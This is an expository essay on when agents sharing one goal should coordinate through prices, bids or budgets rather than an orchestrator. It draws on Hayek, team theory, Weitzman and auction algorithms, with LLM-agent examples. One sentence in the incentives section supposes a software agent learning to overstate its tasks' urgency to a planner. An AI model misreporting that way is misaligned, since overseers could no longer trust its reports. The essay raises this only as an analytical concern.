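# When agents that share one objective should coordinate through internal markets

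## What an internal market is, and why agents with one goal might want one

An internal market uses prices, bids or budgets to divide work or resources among agents that all serve one principal or goal. The agents may be departments of a firm, branches of a charity, or programs running on one company's computers. Unlike traders in an ordinary market, they are all judged by the same overall result, although one agent may know things that the others do not. It is not obvious why such agents should use prices, since they could do what a competent planner told them.

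Take a small case. An operator runs three software agents overnight to get a program ready for release. One repairs a fault, one runs tests and one writes the manual. They share a machine with six free hours, and each further hour adds something to the quality of the release, in points that the operator has chosen:

| Agent | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
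| Testing | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Manual | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The operator could use an orchestrator, a central agent or program that splits up tasks and assigns them. An orchestrator that has the whole table picks the six largest entries. Repair gets three hours, testing two and the manual one, for 42 points. (Two hours each would yield 37.)

The operator could instead charge for the hours. The scheduler posts a price, each agent asks for every hour that is worth more than the price, and the scheduler raises the price until the agents ask for no more hours than are available. At a price of 1.5 they ask for seven hours, and at 3 they ask for six, with exactly the same split as the orchestrator's. The operator could also use bids. A bid is a number stating what a task or resource is worth in an agent's hands, or what the agent would charge, and here the six highest bids would win. The operator might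 add a budget, a limited stock of real or artificial currency that caps an agent's total claims, so that an agent that bids high for one hour has less left for the next.

A seventh hour would add 2 points, the largest unused entry. Economists call this the shadow price of machine time. A shadow price is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. It exists whether or not anybody charges it, and an orchestrator deciding whether to rent a second machine would need it as much as a trader would.

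### Four things that go by the name of market

The word "market" covers several devices in this literature, and they need quite different things from the agents.

A program can compute prices that nobody pays. Many large language models are mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Without correction, the router tends to overload some experts and leave others idle. The company DeepSeek deals with this by adding a small adjustable number to the score the router gives each expert. After every batch of training data, the procedure lowers that number a little for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, showed that this adjustment amounts to a price update for the problem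 of assigning tokens to experts, even though the experts are blocks of arithmetic with no stake in whether the router picks them.

An auction can likewise be just a way of computing an answer. Bertsekas's *Auction Algorithms* describes a method for matching *n* persons to *n* objects so as to maximise total benefit. A person without a satisfactory object takes the one that offers the most benefit net of price, displaces whoever held it, and raises its price until it is slightly worse than the second-best choice. The rounds go on until every person has an object whose net benefit is at or near the best available to them. The "persons" are rows in a table of numbers and have no interests of their own. *Agora* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The system computes each model's bid itself, by estimating the model's chance of success on a task, correcting the estimate for over-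 or underconfidence, and subtracting a charge for money and delay.

Rationing by budget is mostly useful where claimants would otherwise ask for too much. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues had in mind shared research networks, where many groups compete for the same machines to run their own experiments. They also listed problems with artificial money: heavy users run out of it, other users hoard it, and starting grants to newcomers cause inflation. Budgets have a more limited use among agents that want nothing for themselves, where an operator can give more currency to the jobs it cares about most. In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) studied this use of currency to set priorities in a working market for the idle time of office workstations.

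Lastly, profit can serve as a learning signal. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a population of agents from one language model with many different prompts. The agents bid for the right to take the next step on a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and keeps any reward that the step earns. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and adds altered copies of rich ones. The payments thus handle credit assignment, which means working out how much each step or agent contributed to the final result. Each agent's bid is fixed when it enters, so no agent lowers its bid to earn more, and the population learns through selection rather than through agents pursuing profit.

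Of these devices, only budget rationing relies much on self-interested agents. Evidence for one device is also weak evidence for another. For example, a price-like adjustment evens out the load inside a neural network, but this gives little reason to think that a firm's departments should bid for office space.

### The planner who could copy any market

The case against internal markets is short. Let agent *i* hold private information θᵢ. In a market the agent turns that information into a bid by some rule, bᵢ = sᵢ(θᵢ), and the market turns the bids into an allocation, g(b₁, …, bₙ). Now suppose the agents simply report their information, honestly, to a planner. The planner can work out what each agent would have bid, feed the bids into g, and order the allocation that comes out:

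f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

The market can at most match the best planner, because that planner can achieve whatever the market achieves and may also find another f that does better.

The argument holds even if the agents are selfish. Economists call the general result the Revelation Principle. If the planner commits to playing each agent's best strategy on its behalf, an agent can gain nothing by lying that it couldn't have gained by bidding differently in the market. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, lists the result's assumptions: messages and the planner's information processing are free, contracts can be arbitrarily complicated, agents do not collude, and the planner can commit to a rule.

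Those are strong assumptions, and anyone arguing for an internal market has to show which of them fails. When agents share one goal, there are three main possibilities. The relevant knowledge may be spread among the agents in a form that is hard to communicate. Messages and computation may require too many resources. Or the agents' incentives may have drifted from the goal, so that their reports are no longer honest.

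### Hayek on what each person must know

In a dispute about socialism, the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for using markets when knowledge is scattered. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that for someone with all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he objected that nobody has or could have all that information.

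Hayek had everyday knowledge in mind, such as a shipper knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, or a foreman knowing which machine is idle. He called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and he thought it could not reach a central board as statistics, because compiling statistics lumps together things whose differences matter for the decision at hand. It also goes out of date quickly. For both reasons, he thought the person on the spot should decide.

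But the person on the spot does not know what is happening elsewhere. Prices let them respond to it anyway. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin turns up or a mine closes, and users of tin need not know which. The price rises, so they use less, some switch to substitutes, and the prices of the substitutes move in turn. Hayek thought the most significant fact about the system was this "economy of knowledge", meaning how little each participant has to know to act rightly. The overnight machine works the same way. If it loses an hour, leaving five, the price has to climb above 4 before demand fits supply. The manual-writing agent then drops out without learning that the machine lost an hour.

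Hayek argued in the essay that even a single controlling mind with all the data would not recalculate everything at each small change. It would give each scarce resource a numerical index of its importance to the whole plan, effectively a shadow price, and adjust quantities by looking at those indices. This argument matters especially for agents with a single goal because, if it is right, prices are useful to a planner too. Whether anyone should trade at those prices is a separate question.

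Only part of Hayek's argument carries over. He was writing about people whose ends only they know how to rank. A shared objective removes that difficulty, since the operator in the example chose the points. Local facts must still be collected, but software may make this easier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI turns tacit know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and gives it the capacity to use that data. They point to Walmart, whose central systems can draw on detailed till records to learn things that once only the local shopkeeper knew. In their model, this pushes control towards the centre, most strongly where local decisions depend on one another.

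A similar doubt applies to language models, since an operator that runs all of them can presumably watch how they perform. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) reply in *MarketBench* that a model's fit to a particular task is hard to predict even when its design is public, and that an agent also includes tools, a working environment and stored information, some of which the operator may not see. They give a simple model of what the agent's own signal is worth, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose a finished task is worth 10. A cheap agent costs 1 to run and can do half of all tasks, while a strong agent costs 3 and can do 80% of them, independently of the first. The average gain per task is 4 from always using the cheap agent, 5 from always using the strong one, and 5 from running both. If each agent knows in advance whether it can do the task and bids accordingly, the cheap agent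 works whenever it can, the strong one works when only it can, and neither runs when both would fail. The average gain then rises to 7.3.

The extra points come from the private signal, and a bid is only one format for sending it. An orchestrator that asked both agents "can you do this one?" would also get 7.3 if they answered truthfully. Fradkin and Krishnan concede that bidding adds little when an agent's self-assessment is a noisy restatement of what the principal already knows.

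### Messages, computation and drifting incentives

A planner can cope with scattered knowledge if the agents are honest and reporting takes no time or effort, but it usually does. The table for the overnight machine has only twelve entries, but an agent that could use zero to four units of each of ten resources would have to value nearly ten million combinations. A price list for those resources would have only ten numbers. Whether ten numbers are enough depends on how the values combine. Team theory, the study of decision-makers with one common payoff but different information, covers the related question of which messages are worth the effort of sending.

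Computation raises the same worry. Qi and colleagues object to orchestrators because all information and every decision must pass through one place, which slows the system down and gives it a single point of failure. This seems right, but a central hub can also need fewer connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a hub needs only *n* links to its *n* members, while full decentralisation needs *n*(*n* − 1). In a short note, *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, Cosma Shalizi also points out that the textbook guarantee of market equilibrium requires a market for every contingency, so participants must follow an enormous number of prices. Moving from a central planner to such markets would replace one agent's impossible planning problem with unbearable transaction costs for a great many agents. He suspects, but does not prove, that there is a trade-off between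 the two.

Incentives are the remaining weak point. A division head who is supposed to serve the firm's goal may pursue her own bonus instead, and a software agent trained to finish as many of its own tasks as possible may have learned to overstate their urgency. A planner who relies on such reports will plan badly, but a market won't necessarily do better. As Mookherjee stresses, agents who hold delegated power can use it for their own ends, so divergent incentives are usually a drawback of decentralisation, to be weighed against the messages and computation it saves. An agent can inflate a bid in an auction much as it can inflate a report to an orchestrator. A market can charge the agent for doing so, but that helps only if the agent cares about the money.

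### How the idea entered computing

Computer scientists first wrote about charging users for machine time in the late 1960s, when many people began to share one large computer. Shneidman and colleagues explain that interest faded because the schemes were complicated for what they delivered, and because most shared systems were cooperative and under one controller. Agents that share an objective work under conditions close to these, so the precedent weighs against using internal markets for them.

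Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed a more ambitious version of the idea in *Markets and Computation*. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, pieces of software own, buy and sell storage, processor time and services. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, suggested auctioning each slice of processor time to the highest-bidding process, with more urgent tasks bidding more. Miller and Drexler were chiefly interested in networks with many owners, but they also considered the case where one user owns everything. Currency then only circulates among that user's own software. This uses some computation, but they hoped it would yield information that helps to coordinate the work. They wrote that the point of paying software is to guide its choices, not to make it work harder.

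They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" rather than markets everywhere. Drawing on Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist, they argued that for small enough transactions the accounting would use more resources than flexible prices could save. In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman (1993) later made the approach more exact by having a program set up an artificial economy, compute its equilibrium, and use the result to determine what each agent should do.

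Language models have revived interest in internal markets. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of small models closed 82% of the accuracy gap between a small model working alone and a much larger one on a research task. The market cost about a tenth as much as the larger model, including the market's own assessor. This result is encouraging for teams of small models, but it does not isolate what the auction contributed, because the comparison is with single models and an orchestrator might have directed the same team just as well.

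### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Most of the evidence shows that a market worked without showing that it beat a planner. Proofs come closest to showing this, since they establish exactly when prices suffice, but they don't establish how often real tasks meet those conditions. Simulations can test a market and a planner on the same problem and count every message, but the researcher who builds the simulation also decides how good the planner is and how heavily to penalize each message.

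Neural network training runs provide precise measurements at a useful scale. Han and Zhong, for example, trained 216 models of a billion parameters each in their search for good settings. These runs are evidence only about computed prices, because no agent in them could misreport anything. Experiments in which agents learn from profit are hard to interpret for a different reason. Auctions, payments, bankruptcy and prompt rewriting all operate at once, so an improvement may be due more to one than to another. The most direct evidence on whether to use bidding or an orchestrator comes from tests that hold the models and tasks fixed and change only the rule for assigning work, although a result on software repairs may not apply to other jobs.

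In organisations that have run internal markets, people with careers and departments to protect have worked under the rules for months or years, which no laboratory experiment reproduces. But the records seldom include a comparable organisation that kept its planner, and a manager who introduces bidding usually changes other things in the same year, so it is hard to isolate the market's effect.

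## Theory of information: when a price message is enough

A planner who has all the agents' information can reproduce any market's outcome, but the agents must first send that information in messages. Often there is time for only a few messages before someone has to act, so each agent must decide based on what it has seen and the little it has heard. Team theory works out which messages are most valuable in that situation.

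Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, chose the team as a first step towards a theory of organisations because it was a particularly simple case. He and Roy Radner later gave the theory its fullest treatment in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, places team theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

The world is in some state *x* that nobody sees in full. Member *i* sees a signal yᵢ = ηᵢ(*x*) and acts on it by a rule, aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ). The team receives one payoff, ω(*x*, a₁, …, aₙ). A designer who knows how likely each state is chooses all the rules together, in advance, to maximize the expected payoff. The value of an extra message is how much it raises that maximum. If the best rules earn an expected 100 without the message and 104 with it, the message is worth sending only if it takes less than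 4 in time and effort.

Arrow (1982) points out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that earlier theories of planning by price let messages go back and forth until the allocation was perfect, which makes sense only if communication is nearly free. Those theories also made almost no use of prior knowledge about supplies or technology. In a team, communication ends before the allocation is perfect, and members rely on probabilities for what they haven't been told.

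### One price, one demand

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, applied this method to the price system of Lange and Lerner, the economists Hayek was arguing against. In their simplest model, *n* enterprises share one scarce resource. A resource manager observes the total supply, *S*, and divides it among the enterprises. Each enterprise manager observes local conditions and makes one local decision, such as which production technique to use. Nobody in the model has private interests, and Groves and Radner compare the setting to a systems engineer programming a set of computers with limited channels between them.

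The output of enterprise *i* is quadratic:

2aᵢKᵢ + 2bᵢLᵢ − Kᵢ² − Lᵢ² − 2qKᵢLᵢ.

Here Kᵢ is the amount of the resource the enterprise receives and Lᵢ is its local decision. The conditions aᵢ and bᵢ describe how productive the resource and the local decision are in that enterprise. (From here on, aᵢ stands for a local condition, not an action.) They vary at random, independently of each other, of conditions in other enterprises and of the supply. The squared terms produce diminishing returns. The last term makes the two choices interact, and when *q* is negative, each makes the other more useful. All quantities are departures from their normal levels, so a negative Kᵢ means less of the resource than usual. The team aims to maximize expected total output.

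Groves and Radner compare four information structures, which differ in what the managers know when they decide:

| Structure | Each enterprise manager knows | The resource manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | own aᵢ and bᵢ | *S* |
| One exchange of price and demand | own aᵢ and bᵢ, and *S* | *S*, and one number from each enterprise |
| Full reports to the centre | own aᵢ and bᵢ, and *S* | everything |
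| Full communication everywhere | everything | everything |

In the second structure, the resource manager announces a price *p* and each enterprise replies with the quantity that would maximise its profit at that price. At this point the resource manager knows nothing but the supply, so the price can depend only on *S*, and announcing one amounts to announcing the other. With equal weights on all the enterprises' outputs, the reply works out as

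(vᵢ − p/2)/(1 − q²), where vᵢ = aᵢ − qbᵢ.

The resource manager knows *p* and *q*, so the reply reveals only vᵢ. When q = −½, for instance, an enterprise with a = 3 and b = 0 sends the same demand as one with a = 2 and b = 2, because vᵢ is 3 for both.

That compression loses nothing that matters. Groves and Radner prove that one exchange of price and demand earns exactly as much as full reports to the centre. An extra unit of the resource is worth as much to an enterprise as its output rises once the manager there has adjusted the local decision, and this depends on aᵢ and bᵢ only through vᵢ. Under both structures, the best allocation gives each enterprise an equal share of the supply, corrected for how far its vᵢ lies above or below the average:

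Kᵢ = S/n + g(vᵢ − v̄), with g = 1/(1 − q²(n − 1)/n).

The proof covers any other message an enterprise might compute from what it knows. It also extends to many resources and many local decisions, where messages shrink more. An enterprise that uses three resources and makes twenty local decisions needs to send three numbers instead of twenty-three.

Full communication everywhere does better than the single exchange because each enterprise manager knows exactly how much of the resource will arrive and can fit the local decision to it. But this advantage stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises join, while the gain from the single exchange keeps growing with their number, so the percentage loss from using only the single exchange goes to zero. If the supply never varies, the loss as a fraction of the gain is q²/((1 − q²)n), where n is the number of enterprises. With q = −½, that is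 about 11% for three enterprises and about 1% for thirty.

These are strong results for price messages, but the resource manager in this scheme is not running a market. It uses a formula to divide the supply based on the demands at the announced price. Those demands need not add up to the supply, and no one searches for a price at which they would. An orchestrator could likewise ask each agent how much machine time it would want at a stated price, then decide the allocation itself.

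### Why the managers should not maximise profit

Groves and Radner also found that managers who follow the optimal rules do not maximise profit at any price that is the same for all enterprises. For example, with three enterprises, q = −½, a normal supply and vᵢ values of 3, 0 and −3, the formula gives g = 1.2. The first enterprise then receives 3.6 units more than usual, the second its usual amount and the third 3.6 units fewer.

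The first manager has to make the local decision before learning this. The manager knows that v₁ is 3 but not what the others have reported. Since unusual conditions elsewhere average out to zero, the best forecast is 2.4 extra units, and the local decision should suit that forecast. A manager maximising profit at the normal price would plan for the quantity demanded, 4 units, and so choose a technique for a delivery that won't arrive. To plan correctly, the first manager needs a price 2.4 above normal, the second needs the normal price, and the third needs a price 2.4 below normal.

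So the right message for an agent to send can be a demand that it should not act on. The proof supports using a market's messages to coordinate agents, but it does not support giving each agent an account and telling it to maximize its own profit. For self-interested managers, Groves devised profit formulas, with prices that depend on the quantity delivered, that would lead them to follow the optimal rules.

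In the one-resource model the conflict fades as the team grows, since each manager's forecast moves closer to the quantity demanded. Groves and Hart (1982) proved a related result in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*. Each firm submits one demand based only on local information. Firms then "grab" exactly what they asked for until the resource runs out, and later firms get nothing. If firms calculate their demands suitably, output per firm approaches the best that any rule could achieve as the team grows, even with a complete exchange of information. Demands that maximise profit at a given price do nearly as well in large teams, even if that price would not balance supply and demand, provided that returns diminish in a stronger sense.

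This partly restores the case for profit-seeking, but it strengthens the case for a queue just as much. With thousands of independent firms, total demand is so predictable that almost any sensible procedure is close to optimal, so both the advantages and the disadvantages of prices relative to a simple rule set in advance shrink.

Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, study a different way to reduce communication. They give the resource manager full information and ask whether the process managers, who correspond to Groves and Radner's enterprise managers, need it too. In a large team whose processes have independent and identically distributed conditions, sharing this information with the process managers adds approximately nothing to average output per process. The theorem doesn't address how the resource manager gets the information, so it supports a well-informed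 planner with local discretion at least as much as it supports prices.

All these results depend heavily on the assumption that shocks are independent. Groves and Radner defend it as reasonable when the shocks are local variations in technology, working conditions and supply. It is less plausible for twenty software agents that run on the same language model, which may all find the same kind of task difficult on the same night. Groves and Radner's theorem on large teams also requires that some minimum fraction of the enterprises use each resource. A specialised tool that only two agents ever need fails that condition however many other agents there are.

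### Posting a price or giving an order

Groves and Radner's resource manager hears the demands before allocating resources, but often the centre has to commit first. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether the centre should then order an amount or name a price and let the producer choose the amount that maximises profit. With perfect knowledge the two are equivalent, because for every order there is a price that leads to the same output. They are no longer equivalent when the producer learns something about costs that the centre does not know.

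Let *d* be the difference between actual output and the best fixed order. Near that order, one more unit brings a benefit of B′ + B″d and costs C′ + C″d + u. The symbols have these meanings:

- B′ and C′ are the expected marginal benefit and marginal cost at the ordered amount. They are equal, since otherwise a different order would be better.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative, because each further unit is worth less than the one before.
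- C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and it is positive.
- u is a shock to marginal cost that only the producer sees. Its average is zero and its variance is σ².

The best price to post is C′. The producer adjusts output until marginal cost equals the price, so C″d + u = 0 and d = −u/C″. Compared with the order, benefit changes by B′d + B″d²/2 and cost changes by (C′ + u)d + C″d²/2. Since B′ and C′ cancel, the net gain is

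−ud + (B″ − C″)d²/2.

Putting in d = −u/C″ and averaging over the shocks gives the advantage of prices over orders:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The centre should post a price when Δ is positive and give an order when it is negative. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because it harms both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to costs.

Take σ² = 4 and C″ = 2. If B″ = −1, then Δ = 4 × (−1 + 2)/8 = 0.5, and the price is better. If B″ = −4, then Δ = 4 × (−4 + 2)/8 = −1, and the order is better. Suppose that marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected. Under a price, the producer makes one unit fewer when costs are high and one more when they are low, which saves 1 in costs on average. But the varying output also reduces the organisation's average benefit, by 0.5 when B″ = −1 and by 2 when B″ = −4.

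The same reasoning explains why a need for exact totals favours orders. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Naming a price would get flights from whoever could provide them most cheaply, but the number of flights would be uncertain. Too few would mean disaster, and extra ones would be useless. The same is true of ball bearings inside a large manufacturer. If they run short, the machines and materials waiting for them stand idle along the line, whereas surplus bearings go into storage. In both examples the value of one more unit drops abruptly at the required total, which corresponds to a very large negative B″.

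Orders also work better relative to prices when marginal cost is flatter. If C″ falls from 2 to 0.5 in the first case, the advantage of prices drops from 0.5 to −4, because a small error about costs causes a large change in output. Software agents may often be in this position, since the hundredth call to a language model usually costs about as much as the first.

Prices work better with many producers, provided that the producers' costs move independently. Some produce more than expected and others less, so total output is steadier, while the saving from using the cheapest producers remains. If the variance of each producer's marginal cost stays at 4, Weitzman's general formula changes the advantage of prices in the second case from −1 to 1 − 2/n for *n* independent producers, which is positive when *n* is greater than two. But if the correlation between the producers' costs is one half,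 the advantage is −1/n, which is never positive.

Shocks to costs and benefits can also arrive together. In a crisis, an agent's work may become more expensive just when the organisation needs more of it, and an agent that faces a fixed price would then do less. In the first case above, a covariance of 1 between the two shocks is enough to eliminate the advantage of prices.

Weitzman doubted the practical value of internal prices. He wrote that firms almost never let administered transfer prices and profit-seeking allocate their internal resources, and so the price system "does not itself pass the market test". He noted that Ford and General Motors had run limited trials about a decade earlier, but both returned to more traditional planning. He conceded that the inference is not strict, since firms may exist precisely to handle the kinds of production that prices handle badly.

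### Sending more than one number

Weitzman restricted the centre to one price or one quantity because he thought anything more elaborate would be too complicated to draw up and understand. This is a reasonable view of contracts between people, but a program can read a long schedule as easily as a single number. Suppose the centre sends the producer the whole marginal benefit line, B′ + B″d, as a price that falls as output rises. The producer then stops where marginal cost meets marginal benefit, and the average gain over a fixed order is σ²/(2(C″ − B″)). In the two cases this gives:

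| Message from the centre | Gain when B″ = −1 | Gain when B″ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0 | 0 |
| One price | 0.5 | −1 |
| Price schedule | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The schedule beats both simple instruments each time. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) attributes the general form of this objection to Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued in 2002 that sufficiently rich price instruments can outperform quantity controls.

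Kang gives a new reason for orders, which holds even when the regulator can use any price schedule. His regulator knows how much people want a good and how much their consumption benefits others on average, but not which people produce the benefit. With vaccination, the people keenest to get vaccinated may already be cautious, so most of the benefit to others would come from vaccinating the reluctant. A subsidy that leaves the reluctant unvaccinated could therefore do almost nothing for others. A regulator who judges each policy by its worst case will choose either a mandate or no intervention. If the regulator knows that keener people produce larger benefits, a uniform subsidy is optimal. Kang extends the worst-case argument to Weitzman's kind of uncertainty, where it again favours a quantity control. Whether an operator should reason this way depends on how much data it has. One that has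 logged thousands of similar jobs can estimate how demand relates to the benefits for others.

When several producers share a task whose total must be exact, the centre can combine the two methods. Weitzman notes that it can fix the total by command and let a market divide it, as with tradable pollution rights or ration tickets that people may resell. Likewise, the overnight machine's total is fixed at six hours, and the price only determines who gets which of them. Weitzman's warning about exact totals therefore applies much less to an auction of a fixed supply than to a price posted once and left unchanged.

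### Kinks, sequences and the work of forming a bid

The quadratic formula in both models makes values change smoothly. Groves and Radner report that each of their results has an approximate counterpart when output is not quadratic, but Arrow's example shows that results can be quite different when resources must be combined. Each of several managers holds one resource. A unit of joint output needs one unit of every resource, so the scarcest one limits output and any excess of the others is wasted. Each manager can also use the resource alone, in a less valuable way.

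With full information, every manager would contribute an amount equal to the supply of the scarcest resource. Arrow proves that without any messages, the best rule is a common ceiling. Each manager contributes everything they have up to a fixed number *x*\* and puts the rest to the other use. For two managers whose supplies are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and whose units are worth a quarter each in the other use, the ceiling is 5, and the rule captures five-eighths of the gain that full information would bring.

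A price does not reduce communication here. The supplies are fixed, so once the centre announces a price, each manager's reply reveals that manager's entire supply, which amounts to full reporting. A team of agents that each build one indispensable part of a program resembles Arrow's managers more than Groves and Radner's.

Groves and Radner's model and Weitzman's are both about a single decision. Weitzman says that his comparison becomes irrelevant if the centre can revise its instructions continually and producers respond at once. In a sequence of decisions, an early action can also act as a message, because it can change what later members see. Radner showed that linear rules are optimal for one-off team problems with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008), discusses Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample,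 in which the payoff is still quadratic and the uncertainty still normal, but the decisions come in sequence and the best rules are nonlinear. Finding the best rules can be hard even without a sequence. As *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

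Neither model includes a cost for working out a message. In Groves and Radner's, an enterprise manager knows aᵢ and bᵢ exactly and solves for the profit-maximising demand at no cost. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, regard this as the main weakness of team theory in general. The theory can compare the benefits of almost any pattern of information, but the costs have to come from outside it.

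Weitzman was sceptical even of the claim that prices save messages. Naming the right price takes the same information as naming the right quantity, he argued, so a centre that lacks the information must search for either by trial and error. A price may be a single number, but nobody can say in advance how many rounds of adjustment it will need. If the steps are too small the search takes forever, and if they are too large it never settles. Groves and Radner avoid this problem because their resource manager already knows *q* and the odds of every shock, and can therefore make do with one round. (Computer scientists have since proved lower bounds on how much communication any procedure needs.)

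Language models allow a direct test of the assumption that agents know their own circumstances and can report them. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified a minimal set of facts that settles each one. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread over a team whose coordinator questioned one member at a time than when a single model had them all. The rate fell another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the source material. In a payroll tax problem, for example, one member might have to notice a payment of $5,012 in a longer excerpt instead of being given the figure.

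The teams in these tests exchanged ordinary sentences, not prices, so the results do not show whether a demand message would lose less. A number is harder to garble than a paragraph, but an agent that overlooked the payment would still get its demand wrong, so the second loss would probably remain.

According to Garicano and Prat, giving a team member better information can never lower the team's best expected payoff, because the member could always ignore it. Yet on a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues found that final decisions improved when they withheld messages from members who held source material but none of the decisive facts. The theorem assumes that every member uses the best possible rule, and the models in this experiment evidently did not. A short message may help such agents by leaving out material that would mislead them, an advantage that Groves and Radner had no reason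 to count.

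## Theory of computation: auctions as algorithms, and goods that prices cannot divide

Weitzman objected that searching for a price by trial and error takes too long with small steps and never settles with large ones. An auction can solve one common problem, matching agents to tasks one to one, even if the agents have no wants of their own. For this method, mathematicians can say exactly how a given step size affects running time and accuracy.

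Let aᵢⱼ be the benefit of giving task *j* to agent *i*, with as many tasks as agents. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* gets task *j* and 0 if not. The assignment problem is then a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums:

maximise Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each agent, Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each task, and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

These constraints allow an agent to take half of one task and half of another, but there is always an optimal solution in which every variable is zero or one.

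Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint. Here the variables that belong to the tasks act as prices, pⱼ, and the dual problem is to choose them so as to minimise

D(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ + Σᵢ maxⱼ(aᵢⱼ − pⱼ).

The second sum is what the agents would gain, net of prices, if each could have its favourite task regardless of clashes. The benefit of an assignment equals the prices of all the tasks plus the agents' net benefits, and no agent's net benefit can exceed what it would get from its favourite. So no assignment can be worth more than D(p), whatever the prices, and an assignment's benefit equals D(p) exactly when every agent holds a favourite. Prices at which the agents' favourites do not clash therefore prove that the resulting assignment is the best possible.

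### The auction, bid by bid

Suppose three software agents have to divide three tasks, with these benefits:

| | Repair | Testing | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Choosing the largest entry first gives repair to agent 1, testing to agent 3 and the manual to agent 2, for a total of 18, which is 3 less than the best possible total.

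In Bertsekas's auction, an agent without a task takes its favourite from whoever holds it and bids up the price. The increase is *v* − *w* + ε, where *v* and *w* are the agent's highest and second-highest net benefits and ε is a small fixed number. With prices starting at zero and ε = 0.25, the auction needs four bids:

| Bidder | Net benefit of repair, testing, manual | Bids for | Increment | New price |
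|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10, 8, 3 | Repair | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Agent 2 | 6.75, 5, 2 | Repair | 2 | 4.25 |
| Agent 1 | 5.75, 8, 3 | Testing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent 3 | 2.75, 3.5, 4 | Manual | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agent 2's bid displaces agent 1, which moves to testing. The final assignment is worth 8 + 9 + 4 = 21.

We can use the prices to check how good that is. They add up to 7.5, and each agent's favourite at those prices would give it 5.75, 4.75 and 3.5 respectively after subtracting the price, so D(p) is 21.5. No assignment can total more than that, and since all the benefits are whole numbers, the most any assignment can reach is 21. In general, each agent ends up within ε of its favourite, so the total for *n* agents is within *n*ε of the best. If the benefits are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/*n*, the result is optimal.

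Without the extra ε, the auction can fail. Suppose all three agents value repair and testing at 10 and the manual at 0. With ε = 0, each agent is indifferent between the two good tasks, so its bid doesn't raise the price, and the agents displace one another forever. With ε = 0.25, each bid raises one of the two prices by about 0.5, and it takes about 40 bids for both to reach 10 and one agent to take the manual. If the good tasks were worth 1,000, it would take about 4,000 bids. Bertsekas reports that for many types of problem the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the largest benefit divided by ε. This is the trade-off Weitzman described, except that here the designer can work out both sides before starting.

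Two methods can shorten these price wars. The first is to run the auction with a large ε, then use the final prices as the starting prices for a run with a smaller ε. Bertsekas (1988) showed that the worst-case work then grows only with the logarithm of the largest benefit. The second method is more natural for agents that share an objective. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes "cooperative" bidding, in which the procedure detects that a group of bidders has reached an impasse and resolves it for all of them together.

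An orchestrator that already has the whole table can run the auction inside a single program. This may be worth doing because the method is fast on important types of problem and many processors can compute bids at once. A router that balances load across a neural network's experts uses the same kind of dual price, and teams of robots use related auctions to divide up places to visit.

### Two machines and no workable price

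Each agent in the assignment problem wants one task. Prices have trouble allocating complements, which are items worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives a small example. Let the items be two machines, A and B. Agent 1 has a job that needs both machines at once and is worth 3, so either machine alone is worth 0 to it. Agent 2 has a job that runs on either machine and is worth 2.

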